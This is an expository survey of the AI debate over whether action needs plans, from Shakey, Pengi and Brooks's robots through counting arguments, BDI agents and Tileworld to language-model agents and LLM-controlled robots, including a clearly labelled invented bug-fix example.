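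On the *plan-as-program* view, a planner works out the steps and a simple executor carries them out. The executor has no information about the task beyond the plan. It cannot rearrange or replace steps, and when it runs into a problem it returns control to the planner. Agre and Chapman raise four objections to this view. One is that constructing such plans is computationally intractable, which Chapman had tried to show with formal proofs.

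Another objection is that the world changes in ways the planner did not foresee. If you are going to the kitchen to fetch a pen, you may find the door shut, which Agre and Chapman call a contingency, or notice another pen on the way, which they call an opportunity. A planner can include a branch for a shut door if it anticipates one, but it cannot list everything that might turn out to be an opportunity. The executor would need about as much knowledge as the planner to recognize when the plan no longer made sense.

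Agre and Chapman dismissed systems that call the planner again after a failure, comparing them to a driver who changes direction only after hitting something. This is unfair to Shakey, because PLANEX could use an opportunity, such as skipping a push when it found that the box was already in place. But it could recognize only opportunities that made one of its stored kernels true.

The next objection is that a simple executor needs every step spelled out, which is impossible in a realistic task. Programmers handle such detail with subprograms, and a planner could similarly use a library of subplans that guarantee certain results. Agre and Chapman replied that it is very hard to write a subplan that guarantees its result in all circumstances, and that the executor still could not depart from the plan.

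Their last objection is that the plan-as-program view leaves out much of the work of using a plan, which is connecting its words with the things in front of the agent. An executor can follow the instruction PUT-ON(A, B) only if it can tell which objects are A and B. That would be easy if every object had a bar code, but finding the right suitcase in an airport can require a lot of knowledge about suitcases and airports.

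On the *plan-as-communication* view, using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. The agent interprets the plan in its current situation and decides again at each moment what to do. The plan is one resource among others, such as the arrangement of equipment or a note on a scratch pad. This view is close to Suchman's, and Agre and Chapman acknowledge her influence.

Their main example is a set of directions from Agre's apartment in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to go left out of the door to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area got there without difficulty, even though no sign identified Essex Street at the crossing. The directions also omitted a street that the walkers had to cross and a detour around a fence. The walkers had to realize that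 a driveway was not "the first right". They could identify "the hill" because only one was visible from there.

This example shows how much a short plan can leave to a competent user. Yet all three walkers reached the station by following the directions, and someone who had read them could have predicted most of the turns. As with Suchman's canoeist, the plan largely determined the route but left the details to depend on the situation.

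Videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games provide stronger evidence that people interpret instructions. One player often called "Turn left!", but the other usually did not turn left immediately. Sometimes there was no doorway on the left yet, so the player waited until she reached one. If a monster might be hiding on the right, she turned right to kill it before going left. One player went past the turn to collect an energy pod and then came back. When the only sensible turn was to the right, a player might assume that her partner had mixed up left and right. Neither player treated these responses as disobedience.

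In another case, a player of the game Gauntlet pointed at an imaginary line on the screen and told another player not to go below it. Nobody withdrew the instruction, but everyone later went below the line because they all understood that it was time to attack the monsters there. An executor would need an explicit condition for when the instruction expired, but the players could tell from their shared knowledge of the game.

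Agre and Chapman proposed that people use their own plans in much the same way, and that children learn to plan by first using language in shared activities. The tapes do not test this proposal. People who make their own plan already know what they meant by it, so they may have less to interpret than people following a partner's instruction.

Chapman's later program Sonja played a video game and could take advice from a person while it played. It could also play without advice, so an instruction helped it choose among things it could already do. Sonja showed that a machine could use instructions in this way, at least in one game that its designer knew well.

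### Kirsh's objection and Brooks's reply

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that machines without concepts could do a surprising amount. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he questions the further claim, which he attributes to Brooks, that 97% of human activity is done without concepts. The exact figure should not be taken too seriously, since it is hard to see how anyone could count activities to check it.

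Kirsh used the term *situation-determined* for behavior in which perception is enough to settle the next action. Solving a jigsaw puzzle is an example if the shapes of the pieces and the partly finished picture constrain the choice enough that a person can look for the piece that fits and never place one wrongly. The looking may be difficult, but the person doesn't have to reason about future moves. Herbert's search for cans and Pengi's choice of kicks are also situation-determined.

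Other tasks require what Kirsh calls concepts. Someone who has the concept *red* can recognize what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red. Someone with a concept of an individual can recognize a person as the same one they met last week. Pengi could not recognize its bees in this way, because the-bee-I-am-chasing refers to whichever bee has that role now, whether or not that bee was chasing the penguin earlier.

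Kirsh defends more than planning. He lists several kinds of thought that use concepts without needing a detailed model of the world, including remembering similar cases, taking advice, leaving reminders and preparing for later. He also argues that such thought can be fast, since people composing a sentence choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. The time pressure in Pengo therefore does not prove that fast action is free of concepts.

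One possible response is that everyday life is more like the jigsaw puzzle than one might expect. Agre and Horswill argue in *Lifeworld Analysis* that people arrange familiar places so that individual decisions stay simple, for example by keeping cups in cupboards. This enlarges the part of life in which the situation determines what to do. But someone has to do the arranging, and Kirsh lists thoughtful preparation among the activities that need concepts.

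Brooks had a general answer to critics who said his approach could not do some particular task, though he did not name Kirsh. He pointed out that nobody complains when a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it would be unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because elephants don't play chess. He argued that since classical researchers could work on one limited domain at a time, he should be able to do the same.

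That is a reasonable defense of his research program, but it does not answer Kirsh. Brooks also claimed to have found the foundation of intelligence in general, and Kirsh doubted that success with insect-like behavior was good evidence for this. A better test would be a task in which the right action depends on something the robot cannot currently perceive, such as an appointment tomorrow. More robots that avoid walls and follow people would not settle the matter. Brooks admitted that both sides were relying on hope, since neither had shown that its methods would generalize. Classical systems reasoned well in very simple worlds, while his robots did simple things in complicated ones.

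### Hybrid robots

Brooks called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" but did not pursue combining them. Other robot builders combined them in the 1990s, often using the three-layer designs named in Gat's title. The bottom layer contains fast connections between sensing and action for behaviors such as obstacle avoidance. The middle layer chooses which of these behaviors to run and responds when one fails. The top layer does slower work, including planning, while the others keep the robot moving.

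These designs combine ideas from both sides. The planner does not have to specify every turn of the wheels, because the lower layers can deal with a chair in the way. But the robot can still take into account a route or a deadline that is not apparent from its present surroundings. Kirsh thought this kind of task would be difficult for reactive machines.

Two robots with the same three layers, including a planner at the top, could differ in whether they use a plan as a program or as a resource, depending on what the middle layer is allowed to do with it. If the middle layer has to carry out the planner's steps in order and request a new plan whenever one fails, the robot is a more capable version of Shakey. If it can request advice from the planner, compare it with sensor readings and ignore it, the plan is closer to a resource.

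## Theoretical arguments over whether action needs a plan

Brooks's robots and Pengi acted without stored plans in places that their designers knew well. To judge how far the method extends, both sides also argued from theory. In one dispute, critics of planning argued that searching for a plan when the agent needs one could take too long, and defenders of planning replied that storing the right responses beforehand could take up too much memory.

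### How hard planning is

Chapman worked on planners before he helped write Pengi. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987), he proved that no procedure can decide, for every planning problem of a certain general kind, whether a plan exists. He showed that a set of actions resembling STRIPS operators can imitate any computer program, so deciding whether a plan exists amounts to deciding whether the program halts. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. Chapman's proof needs a starting situation with infinitely many facts, which no robot will meet. He also proved a version for finite starting situations, but it requires actions whose effects depend on the situation in which the agent takes them.

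Tom Bylander studied finite planning problems in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). If n true-or-false statements describe the world, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Bylander's result holds even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects.

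Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long. If n switches represent the digits of a binary number, and the only operators add one to that number, then going from all switches off to all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 20 switches, the shortest plan has 1,048,575 steps, although the problem can be described on a page.

These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room. They also support reactive systems less than they may seem to, because the problems themselves are hard, and not only for planners. A reactive agent that quickly reached the goal in every solvable case would itself be a fast method for solving these problems. As far as anyone knows, the theorems rule out a single efficient method for all problems, so planners and reactive systems both have to rely on easier problems.

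### An action for every situation

Marcel Schoppers proposed a way to do the planning in advance and still react quickly. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he described plans that give an action for every situation the robot might be in. The box problem that STRIPS solved shows the difference. The robot can be in any of three rooms and so can the box, which makes nine situations. The two-step STRIPS plan starts from one of them. A universal plan covers all nine:

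- If the box is in R1, do nothing (three situations).
- If the robot and the box are both in R2, push the box through D1. If both are in R3, push it through D2 (two situations).
- If they are in different rooms and the box is not in R1, go through the door that leads toward the box (four situations).

If a colleague moved the box to R3, a robot with the universal plan would look up its new situation and carry on, whereas PLANEX had to call STRIPS.

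Matthew Ginsberg attacked the idea in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989), with an argument that depends on counting. Suppose the robot's sensors report n yes-or-no features and the robot can choose between two actions. The number of situations and the number of possible policies are

situations = 2ⁿ

policies = 2^(2ⁿ)

Three features give 8 situations and 2⁸ = 256 policies. Twenty features give 1,048,576 situations, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

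A table with one row per situation is impossible at that size, and a small circuit cannot replace it for most policies, because the counting argument applies to circuits too. There are only 2ᴸ descriptions of L bits, so they can specify at most 2ᴸ policies. A format that can express every policy therefore needs some descriptions of at least 2ⁿ bits. With 20 features, descriptions of exactly one million bits can specify at most one policy in 2^48,576. Ginsberg concluded that agents need to do some of their reasoning when they act.

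Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the count is about arbitrary policies, while real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. His test case was the "fruitcake" problem, in which an agent has to stack lettered blocks to spell that word. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, describe how Blockhead, Chapman's adaptation of Pengi, moved a block. Its visual system put one marker on the block and moved a second up the stack to the topmost block. If both markers were in the same place, the block was clear and Blockhead could move it. Otherwise, it removed the top block and checked again.

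Blockhead uses this same routine for all 4,596,553 sets of stacks that nine different blocks can form, which shows that a reactive system doesn't need a separate rule for each state. Vera and Simon seem to come close to saying it does when they object that Pengi needs rules covering every possible state of the game. Some rule does have to apply in each state, but the number of rules need not grow with the number of states.

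Ginsberg's arithmetic and Chapman's reply are both correct. Almost all policies are too big to store, but the policies people want agents to have aren't chosen at random. It is still unknown how many useful tasks have enough structure for their policies to be small enough to store, and a program that stacks blocks isn't enough evidence to settle this.

### Why a simple cook succeeds

Agre and Horswill tried to describe the helpful kind of structure precisely. They use *lifeworld* to mean an environment as its customary activities organize it, so a chef and a mechanic in the same kitchen would have different lifeworlds. Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook. The kitchen contains materials, such as eggs, and tools, such as whisks. An egg goes through a fixed chain of states:

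fresh → broken → beaten → cooked → burnt

In each state, only one action moves the egg forward. A tool gets dirty, but the cook can always return it to its starting state by washing it.

At each clock tick, Toast chooses a material it has started to cook and looks up the action that would advance it. If that action needs a tool that is dirty, Toast cleans the tool first. Toast stores no plan and no model of the kitchen.

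In one run, the program had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and clean up. It put butter in a pan for the omelette, started the toast while the butter melted, and began to set the table while the bread was in the toaster. When the toaster popped, it buttered the toast and then poured the omelette into the pan. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the program was following a carefully prepared schedule.

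Agre and Horswill attribute the success to *factoring*, which lets the cook treat a large problem as several small ones. Ten eggs with five states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states. But the right action for one egg does not depend on the other nine, so one table with five entries is enough for all of them. They also prove that a cook can alternate between two tasks and finish both, as long as the tasks use different objects and each keeps getting a turn.

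The cook still has to choose which egg to work on. Always taking the leftmost unfinished egg is enough, because that egg remains the leftmost unfinished one until it is done. The cook can therefore tell from the arrangement of eggs on the counter which one to continue, without having to remember. If it chose among the eggs in no particular order, it might keep starting new ones and never finish any.

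The proofs assume that the cook can always do nothing without making anything worse, which Agre and Horswill acknowledge is not a trivial assumption. A real egg in a hot pan burns if the cook leaves it too long, so a guarantee that the cook will eventually return to it is not enough. Dishes can also need the same bowls and burners at the same time. Agre and Horswill say that people usually solve this by owning enough of both, though a cook with too many guests may need a schedule.

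The method also requires the important facts to be visible. Vera and Simon report that Jill Larkin studied people making coffee and found that 70 of their 100 errors occurred because crucial information was hidden, such as whether the pot was already full. They also report that the group that built Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, had earlier made robots that navigated buildings on their own but failed badly outdoors. Both cases support Agre and Horswill's explanation because they suggest that simple agents depend on the order around them, but they also show how easily that order can be missing.

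Agre and Horswill accept that nobody could live entirely by reacting, or would want to. They add that activities with many interacting parts are rare, but they don't measure how rare. That leaves their disagreement with Ginsberg partly open, because the rare activities may be the ones people most want a machine to help with.

### Whether a trained network escapes the count

Ginsberg's counting argument applies to any finite description of a policy, including a list of neural network weights. Agre and Chapman wired Pengi by hand, whereas training a network can produce a compact policy without anyone having to describe the structure of the task. Even so, a network with W weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(Wb) policies.

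Suppose a language model has 7 billion 16-bit weights, or about 10¹¹ bits in total, and its input is a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^4,699 such texts, so the weights can store a separately chosen action for only a tiny fraction of them.

The network must therefore treat many texts alike, and its policy is good to the extent that the texts it treats alike call for the same action. Chapman's point about structure also applies here, except that training finds the structure. Good results in familiar situations are evidence that the network has found the structure there, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, where the same similarities may not matter.

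One version of Navlab used a neural network trained on video of the road and the steering of a human driver. It drove well on real roads, but its builders, Dean Pomerleau, Jay Gowdy and Charles Thorpe, reported in 1991 that it could not decide to turn left to reach a goal. At such points, another program took over and followed a route planned on a map.

Trained networks don't necessarily fail this way. This network steered from camera images, and an image of a junction doesn't show where the passengers want to go. A language model's context can include both the destination and a written route. Whether the model uses them well depends on its training and can't be determined by counting policies.

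### Commitment as a way to save effort

The philosopher Michael Bratman, with David Israel and Martha Pollack, defended plans on different grounds in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). An agent with limited time cannot weigh every option at every moment, and having a plan reduces how much it has to think about.

Suppose you have decided to take the nine o'clock train to give a talk. The decision raises the question of how to get to the station. It also lets you turn down an invitation to breakfast at half past nine without weighing the breakfast against the talk. The plan filters the options you consider, and it can do this even if it is vague, since you need not have decided where to sit or what to do on arrival.

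A filter with no exceptions would be dangerous, so Bratman, Israel and Pollack added an override. If the trains are on strike or a friend has an accident, you reconsider the trip even though your plan excludes the alternatives. A more sensitive override makes the agent reconsider more often, which lets it find some better options it would otherwise miss but uses up time that the plan was supposed to save.

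A plan of this kind leaves most of the steps open, so it is not a program. But it constrains the agent more than "one resource among others" suggests, because it rules out options before the agent weighs them. Suchman's canoeist may be committed in the same sense if she stops thinking about the right side of the river once she has decided to go left. Evidence that a plan does not determine each movement would not count against the claim that it rules out options.

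Programmers have turned the idea into belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) explains that a plan in such an agent is a recipe for bringing about some state of affairs. An intention is a state of affairs the agent has committed itself to achieving, together with the activity it uses to get there. Bordini and colleagues let programmers attach to each plan a condition that holds once its goal has been reached. The agent checks these conditions on every cycle and drops any steps that are no longer necessary, much as PLANEX stopped when its last kernel was true.

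An agent's plans can contain reactive rules. For example, a cleaning robot's plan for cleaning the floor could include a rule for responding to a low battery, which would apply only while the robot is trying to clean the floor. In this design, the agent's plans determine which reactions it has available, so plans and reactions are not really alternatives.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how committed an agent should be to its plan. In their version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear, an agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. A *bold* agent completed its current plan before considering another, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and measured the share of available points each agent scored.

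The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. In a fast-changing world the cautious agents did better, because they gave up doomed plans sooner and noticed new opportunities.

Suppose, for example, that a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 units. The cautious agent plans before each move, so it needs 10 × (2 + 1) = 30 units. If the hole lasts for only 20 units, the cautious agent arrives too late to score.

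Suppose instead that the hole vanishes just after each agent's third move. The cautious agent has used 9 units of time by then and will choose another target the next time it plans. The bold agent has used only 5, but it makes seven useless moves before it looks again, at 12 units. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would reach a lasting hole as quickly as the bold one, and boldness would have no advantage.

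Tileworld is very simple, so the speeds at which one agent overtook the other are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. The general trade-off probably does, since it depends only on how long thinking takes and how fast the world changes. The trade-off is relevant to the claim about design, but it doesn't support a general rule for or against following plans closely.

### What counts as a symbol

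Vera and Simon made the more basic objection that the situated-action school's machines were symbolic, though its members often presented them as an alternative to symbolic artificial intelligence. Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that can designate something, such as an object, a sensory stimulus or an action. A symbol system forms such patterns from what its senses detect, stores them, and uses them to produce movement.

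By this definition Brooks's robots qualify, since they turn sonar readings into numbers and process the numbers to decide how to move. Pengi also qualifies. Agre and Chapman had said that its representations were unlike traditional symbols because the-bee-I-am-chasing could refer to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning ordinary words such as "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. Vera had also helped build a model of an expert player of the video game *Super Mario Bros. 3*. The model used labels such as "closest-enemy" within Soar, a standard symbolic system.

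In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon's paper of the same main title, Clancey (1993) objected that their definition of a symbol system is too broad to be useful. It covers vending machines, cats and people, so calling something a symbol system does little to explain how it works. Clancey distinguished symbols that an agent itself interprets from symbols that an outside observer finds in it. For example, a person reads a recipe and wonders what it means, but an organism does neither with its DNA, even though a biologist can read the DNA as a code. Clancey's claim that Pengi has no symbols refers to symbols the agent interprets, while Vera and Simon's claim that it has them includes patterns only an observer interprets.

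The two sides agree on how Pengi is wired, so their disagreement over whether it has symbols is about the meaning of the word "symbol." An engineer who knew every circuit in the program would have nothing more to discover that could settle the question.

Agre objected partly that the symbolic vocabulary makes some things hard to notice, a theme reflected in the title of his reply to Vera and Simon, *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre, 1993). In later work on lifeworlds, Agre and Horswill say that Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell were often unclear about whether problem solving happens wholly in the mind or through interaction with the physical world. The difference hardly matters in chess, which a player can simulate mentally, but it matters a great deal in a kitchen. Vera and Simon concede that early artificial intelligence paid little attention to the difference between internal and external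 representations.

### What counts as a plan

The meaning of "plan" is disputed in a similar way. Vera and Simon say that most plans are strategies that determine each action from current information about the situation, rather than fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for running rapids, for example, would include ways to recover from deviations. By this definition, the rules in Pengi and Toast are close to being plans, although Agre and Chapman contrast plans with routines. The claim that action needs a plan then becomes nearly true by definition, since any agent that responds sensibly must have some way of connecting situations with actions.

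Suchman wrote in 1985 that describing purposeful action as following plans and goals only says again that it is purposeful. She was interested instead in plans that people formulate and can talk about. Clancey also says that people read and follow plans as part of their activity, and he objects to using the word "plan" for hidden processes in the brain.

Vera and Simon's discussion of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows that a real difference remains after the definitions are settled. The player has to move a pile of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. Vera and Simon describe two programs that can solve the puzzle.

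One program keeps a list of goals in memory. Its goals for moving three disks are to move the top two out of the way, move the largest, and then move the two back on top. It divides each two-disk goal the same way. It can list all its moves without checking the puzzle, but if somebody secretly moves a disk, it will be in what Vera and Simon call "deep and incurable trouble".

The other program has no list. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. If another disk is blocking the move, it tries to move the largest blocking disk to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a legal move. After making that move, it checks the position again. It can continue from any position, so interference does not stop it.

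Both programs make the same seven moves from the usual starting position with three disks. Both are symbol systems by Vera and Simon's definition, but only one depends on a stored set of goals. Knowing whether a program depends on stored goals is more useful for predicting what it will do after an interruption than knowing whether it uses symbols.

Vera and Simon add that people new to the puzzle often use versions of the looking strategy and tend to move toward the goal-list strategy as they gain skill. They call this a gradual shift from situated to more planful action. Clancey replies that people are situated whichever strategy they use, because "situated" describes how the brain works, not a way of solving problems. Here too, the two sides could agree about every move a person makes and still disagree about how to describe it.

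### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of the exchange concerns facts about people. Vera and Simon read Suchman as denying any causal relation between plans and actions. They reply that an expert canoeist who has steered around an obstacle will try to return to the planned route, and that anyone who expected to abandon the route would be foolish to enter the rapids. They acknowledge in a footnote that Suchman allowed a plan to determine where the canoeist starts.

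Suchman replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman, 1993). *The New Media Reader* cites that reply for the view, which Suchman also set out elsewhere, that plans are resources for action and do not control it. This leaves the two sides less to disagree about than their original exchange suggests, because both can accept that a canoeist plans a route and that the current affects each stroke.

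They may still differ about how strongly the plan influences her to return to her route after a detour. Giving two canoeists different but equally good routes, and seeing whether each returns to her own, would test this better than watching one canoeist. A single canoeist might return to her route because it is the best way down the river from where she is.

Clancey's claims about the brain are also empirical, so arguments about the definition of a symbol cannot confirm or refute them. He presents them as a simplified set of hypotheses. He proposes that the neural structures that coordinate perception and action are always partly new, so the brain does not store plans or rules and retrieve them unchanged. He also suggests that when people tell themselves what they will do next, saying it already changes how they are prepared to act.

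Both sides accept that reaction has limits. Vera and Simon describe Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers avoid flames by reflex, while a separate component plans the work. Phoenix's designers did not believe that reflexes alone could get several vehicles to meet at a certain place. Clancey does not dispute that people need symbolic reasoning to guide their reactions, but he objects to treating the text of a plan as the same kind of thing as the process of understanding and using it.

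### Four tests of control

These arguments suggest ways to test what a plan does without first agreeing on a definition. An experimenter can remove the plan, alter it, compare it with the agent's actions, or enforce it. The table gives the results to expect if the plan works as a program, serves as a resource for the agent, or has no influence.

| Test | Plan as program | Plan as resource | No influence |
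|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the plan | The agent stops or asks for a new plan | The agent continues, perhaps less well | Nothing changes |
| Alter a step | The agent carries out the altered step, even if it is foolish | The agent follows the change if it makes sense in the situation | Nothing changes |
| Compare the plan with the actions | They match, apart from skips and repeats that a fixed rule explains | They match broadly, with departures that fit the circumstances | They match only where the task itself or chance produces a match |
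| Enforce the plan | Nothing changes | The agent can no longer depart from the plan, for better or worse | The actions change wherever the plan differs from what the agent would have done |

Removing an agent's plan shows whether the agent needs one from outside. The first Tower of Hanoi program cannot continue without its list of goals, while the second never had such a list. But an agent that continues after its plan is removed may have remembered that plan or made a new one.

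The most direct way to test whether a plan influences an agent is to alter the plan. Substituting a step that is clearly wrong in the circumstances shows more about whether the agent treats the plan as a program or a resource than substituting an equally good step, which either kind of agent may follow. Agre and Chapman's arcade players could disregard a mistaken call to turn left, but a simple executor would have tried to obey it.

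Comparing an agent's plan with its actions requires only a record of what happened, so it is the easiest test to apply to agents in ordinary use. It is also the weakest, since different programs can behave identically, as the two Tower of Hanoi programs do until somebody interferes. A match between plan and action is better evidence when the plan makes an arbitrary choice. If four routes are equally good and the agent repeatedly takes the one in its plan, the task does not explain the match. Even then, whatever led the agent to write down that route may also have led the agent to take it, without the written plan having any effect.

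Enforcement, in which a scaffold makes the agent carry out every step of its plan, mainly tests the claim about design. If the agent does worse under enforcement, its departures from the plan were probably useful, and if it does better, they were probably mistakes. The Tileworld results suggest that the answer will depend on how fast the surroundings change and how long replanning takes, so one comparison on one set of tasks would not be enough. Enforcement also replaces the agent's own way of using the plan, so its results can't show by themselves what controlled the agent when it was free to choose.

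## How language-model agents choose actions, compared with planners and reactive robots

The effect of removing, altering or enforcing an agent's plan in an experiment depends on what would otherwise choose the agent's actions. The table compares a typical language-model agent with Shakey, which had a planner, and Pengi, which did not.

| | Shakey | Pengi | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
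| What picks the next action | A fixed rule that finds the last true kernel | Wired rules, with arbitration among them | A trained network that reads the whole context |
| Where the plan sits | In a data structure that the executor checks | Nowhere | In the context, as text among other text |
| What happens when the world changes | The executor skips, repeats or asks for a new plan, once the change is in the robot's model | Another rule applies | Nothing until a message or tool result reports the change, and then whatever the network makes of it |
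| Background knowledge | Operators and facts written by the designers | The designers' knowledge of one game | General knowledge from training, plus what is in the context |

A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the same context should give the same probabilities for the next action. The output of Pengi's central system also depended only on its present input. But that input was the current state of the game, while a language model's input includes its instructions, any plan, and every file and error message still in the context. A decision can therefore influence an action a hundred steps later, provided the scaffold hasn't deleted the relevant text.

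The last row of the table shows what is probably the biggest departure from the classical design. In a language-model agent, the same network usually writes the plan and carries it out, so the executor has the planner's knowledge. Agre and Chapman thought an executor would need that knowledge. With it, the agent can use a step as vague as "reproduce the bug".

A plan in the context also has to compete with everything else there. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured its effect on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute as it reads. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, write a plan near the start of tasks in ALFWorld. They then replayed the same actions and observations to the model without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the hidden states h just before each action:

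contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The contrast is zero if the two states point in the same direction. On average, it was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. The drop doesn't mean the model forgot the plan, because the replayed thoughts and actions could repeat parts of it. The two histories also differed in length. In a small exploratory test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time instead.

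Mehta and Datta also tried deleting old messages. The Llama agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only its standing instructions and the four latest messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. They no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate the uncertainty in these figures. Still, the figures suggest that the agent depended heavily on its record of what it had seen and done, and that keeping the plan did not make up for losing that record.

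### An invented bug fix

The following run is invented to show how an agent might use a plan, so it is not evidence about how real agents behave. An online shop lists a customer's orders 20 to a page. A customer with 41 orders complains that the oldest one never appears. There should be three pages, but she sees links to only two. The agent writes this plan:

1. Find the function that counts pages.
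2. Write a test showing that it returns 2 for 41 orders.
3. Make the function round up.
4. Run all the tests.

| Action | Result | Use of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the function | There are two, one for orders and one for invoices | Reinterprets step 1 as meaning the one for orders |
| Write and run the test | The function returns 3, which is correct | Follows step 2, but the expected error is missing |
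| Open the template that displays the page links | Its loop stops one page too early | Drops step 3 |
| Write a test of the links | The test fails because the third link is missing | Reinterprets step 2 to fit the new suspect |
| Try to replace the faulty line | The editing tool reports that the text does not match the file | No step covers this |
| Read the template again | A formatting program has changed the spacing | Rereads the file instead of trusting the copy in its context |
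| Replace the line | The edit succeeds | Serves the purpose of step 3 in a different file |
| Run all the tests | They pass | Consults the plan and follows step 4 |

A simple executor would have gone from step 2 to step 3 and altered a function that was already correct. PLANEX would have stopped if the relevant kernel had included the statement that the function rounds down, but someone would have had to put that statement in the planner's model. In the invented run, nothing in the scaffold forced the model to detect that the test result undermined the next step, so the model had to do this on its own.

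Rereading the template looks like Brooks's advice to use the world as its own best model, but the agent relied on an old copy until the tool rejected its edit. Its context now contains both versions of the line, so unlike Pengi, which had no old copies, the agent has to treat the later version as current.

Part of the agent's flexibility also came from the editing tool, which replaced text only if it matched what the agent had specified. That check works like a STRIPS precondition. If the tool had replaced lines by number without checking, a similar change to the file could have led the agent to overwrite the wrong line.

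### Where the resemblance to reactive robots ends

Brooks built Allen so that it could avoid people even if its upper layers were slow or broken. A coding agent normally has one model that interprets the request, writes the plan and chooses every action, and the run waits for that model each time. Müller finds Brooks's approach distinctive because it rejects central control, not because it involves a body and physical surroundings, which every robot has. In this respect, a language-model agent is closer to Shakey than to Allen.

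These agents also depend on written representation more than Brooks would have liked. Herbert kept no record of having reached a can, while a coding agent's context records nearly everything it does. Those records let the agent act on things it can't currently perceive, such as a deadline the user mentioned an hour ago. They make it less like Brooks's robots but better suited to the tasks Kirsh had in mind.

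A coding agent has no body, although Etzioni's argument that software is a real environment applies to it. A more practical difference is that files usually stay the same while the model generates text, whereas the bees in Pengo keep moving while the player chooses an action. Agents also seem to have had trouble when they could see only part of their surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents, including ones with leading models, performed poorly and backtracked needlessly when part of a maze was hidden. Partly for this reason, they let the agent see the whole of each simple maze in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

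The agent learns about its situation only through text and, in some cases, images. In this respect it resembles both Suchman's copier and the copier's users. If the agent in the invented run had skipped step 2 and carried out step 3 by adding one to the page count, the function would have returned 4 for 41 orders. The faulty loop would have stopped one page early, after the third link, and the missing order would have appeared. A test of the links would have passed, but any other code that used the function would have received the wrong count.

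That would be a garden path in Suchman's sense, since the mistake produces the evidence that the plan requires. The copier could not have detected the mistake, because it had a fixed set of sensors. A coding agent can run another command, read the function's other uses or ask the customer what she sees. But it will check further only if it suspects a problem, and a passing test gives it little reason to.

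### Combining language models with planners and reactive control

Robots need faster reactions than a large language model can usually supply. Two early systems from 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue, therefore used existing skills for movement and the model to choose among them. Asked to clean up a spilled soda, such a robot might pick up the can, put it in the recycling bin, fetch a sponge and wipe the spill. SayCan combined the model's rating of how useful each skill would be with an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out. Inner Monologue also gave the model feedback on whether a skill had failed, so that it could choose again. Herbert, a reactive robot, had collected soda cans decades earlier, but it could not take requests to fetch other objects.

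O'Brien and Sims (2025), in *Exploring GPT-4 for Robotic Agent Strategy with Real-Time State Feedback*, connected GPT-4 to a humanoid soccer robot. Every two seconds, the model received the goal, the robot's current state and a list of seven tasks, such as looking around, walking to the ball and kicking it. It chose tasks from the list and gave each a priority. Faster software turned these choices into movements and ensured that only one module controlled a motor at a time. The robot read its joints and motion sensor 90 times a second, or 180 times between requests to GPT-4.

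If the robot fell over, a separate module took control from GPT-4 and made the robot stand up. In Brooks's designs, higher layers interfere with lower ones, but here the fast module overrode the slow one. O'Brien and Sims pushed the robot over as it approached the ball in ten simulated runs, and it still succeeded in all of them.

The weak point was the instruction, because a small change in its wording changed the results. The simulated robot scored in two of ten runs when the instruction was "Play soccer" and in nine of ten when it was "Playing soccer". GPT-4 is an old model and ten runs per wording is a small sample, so these results are a poor guide to current robots. They do show that reliable reflexes cannot make up for a model that misinterprets its instruction.

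Another approach uses the language model to write the robot's program before the robot starts to move. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) asked Claude Code to program the humanoid robot Pepper in Playful, a language for reactive behavior. A Playful program lists conditions and actions in no particular order. A robot looking for a ball might have rules to search with its head, look at the ball when it sees one and grasp it when it is close. The robot checks all the rules continuously, and when rules conflict over the same part of its body, it follows the one with the highest priority.

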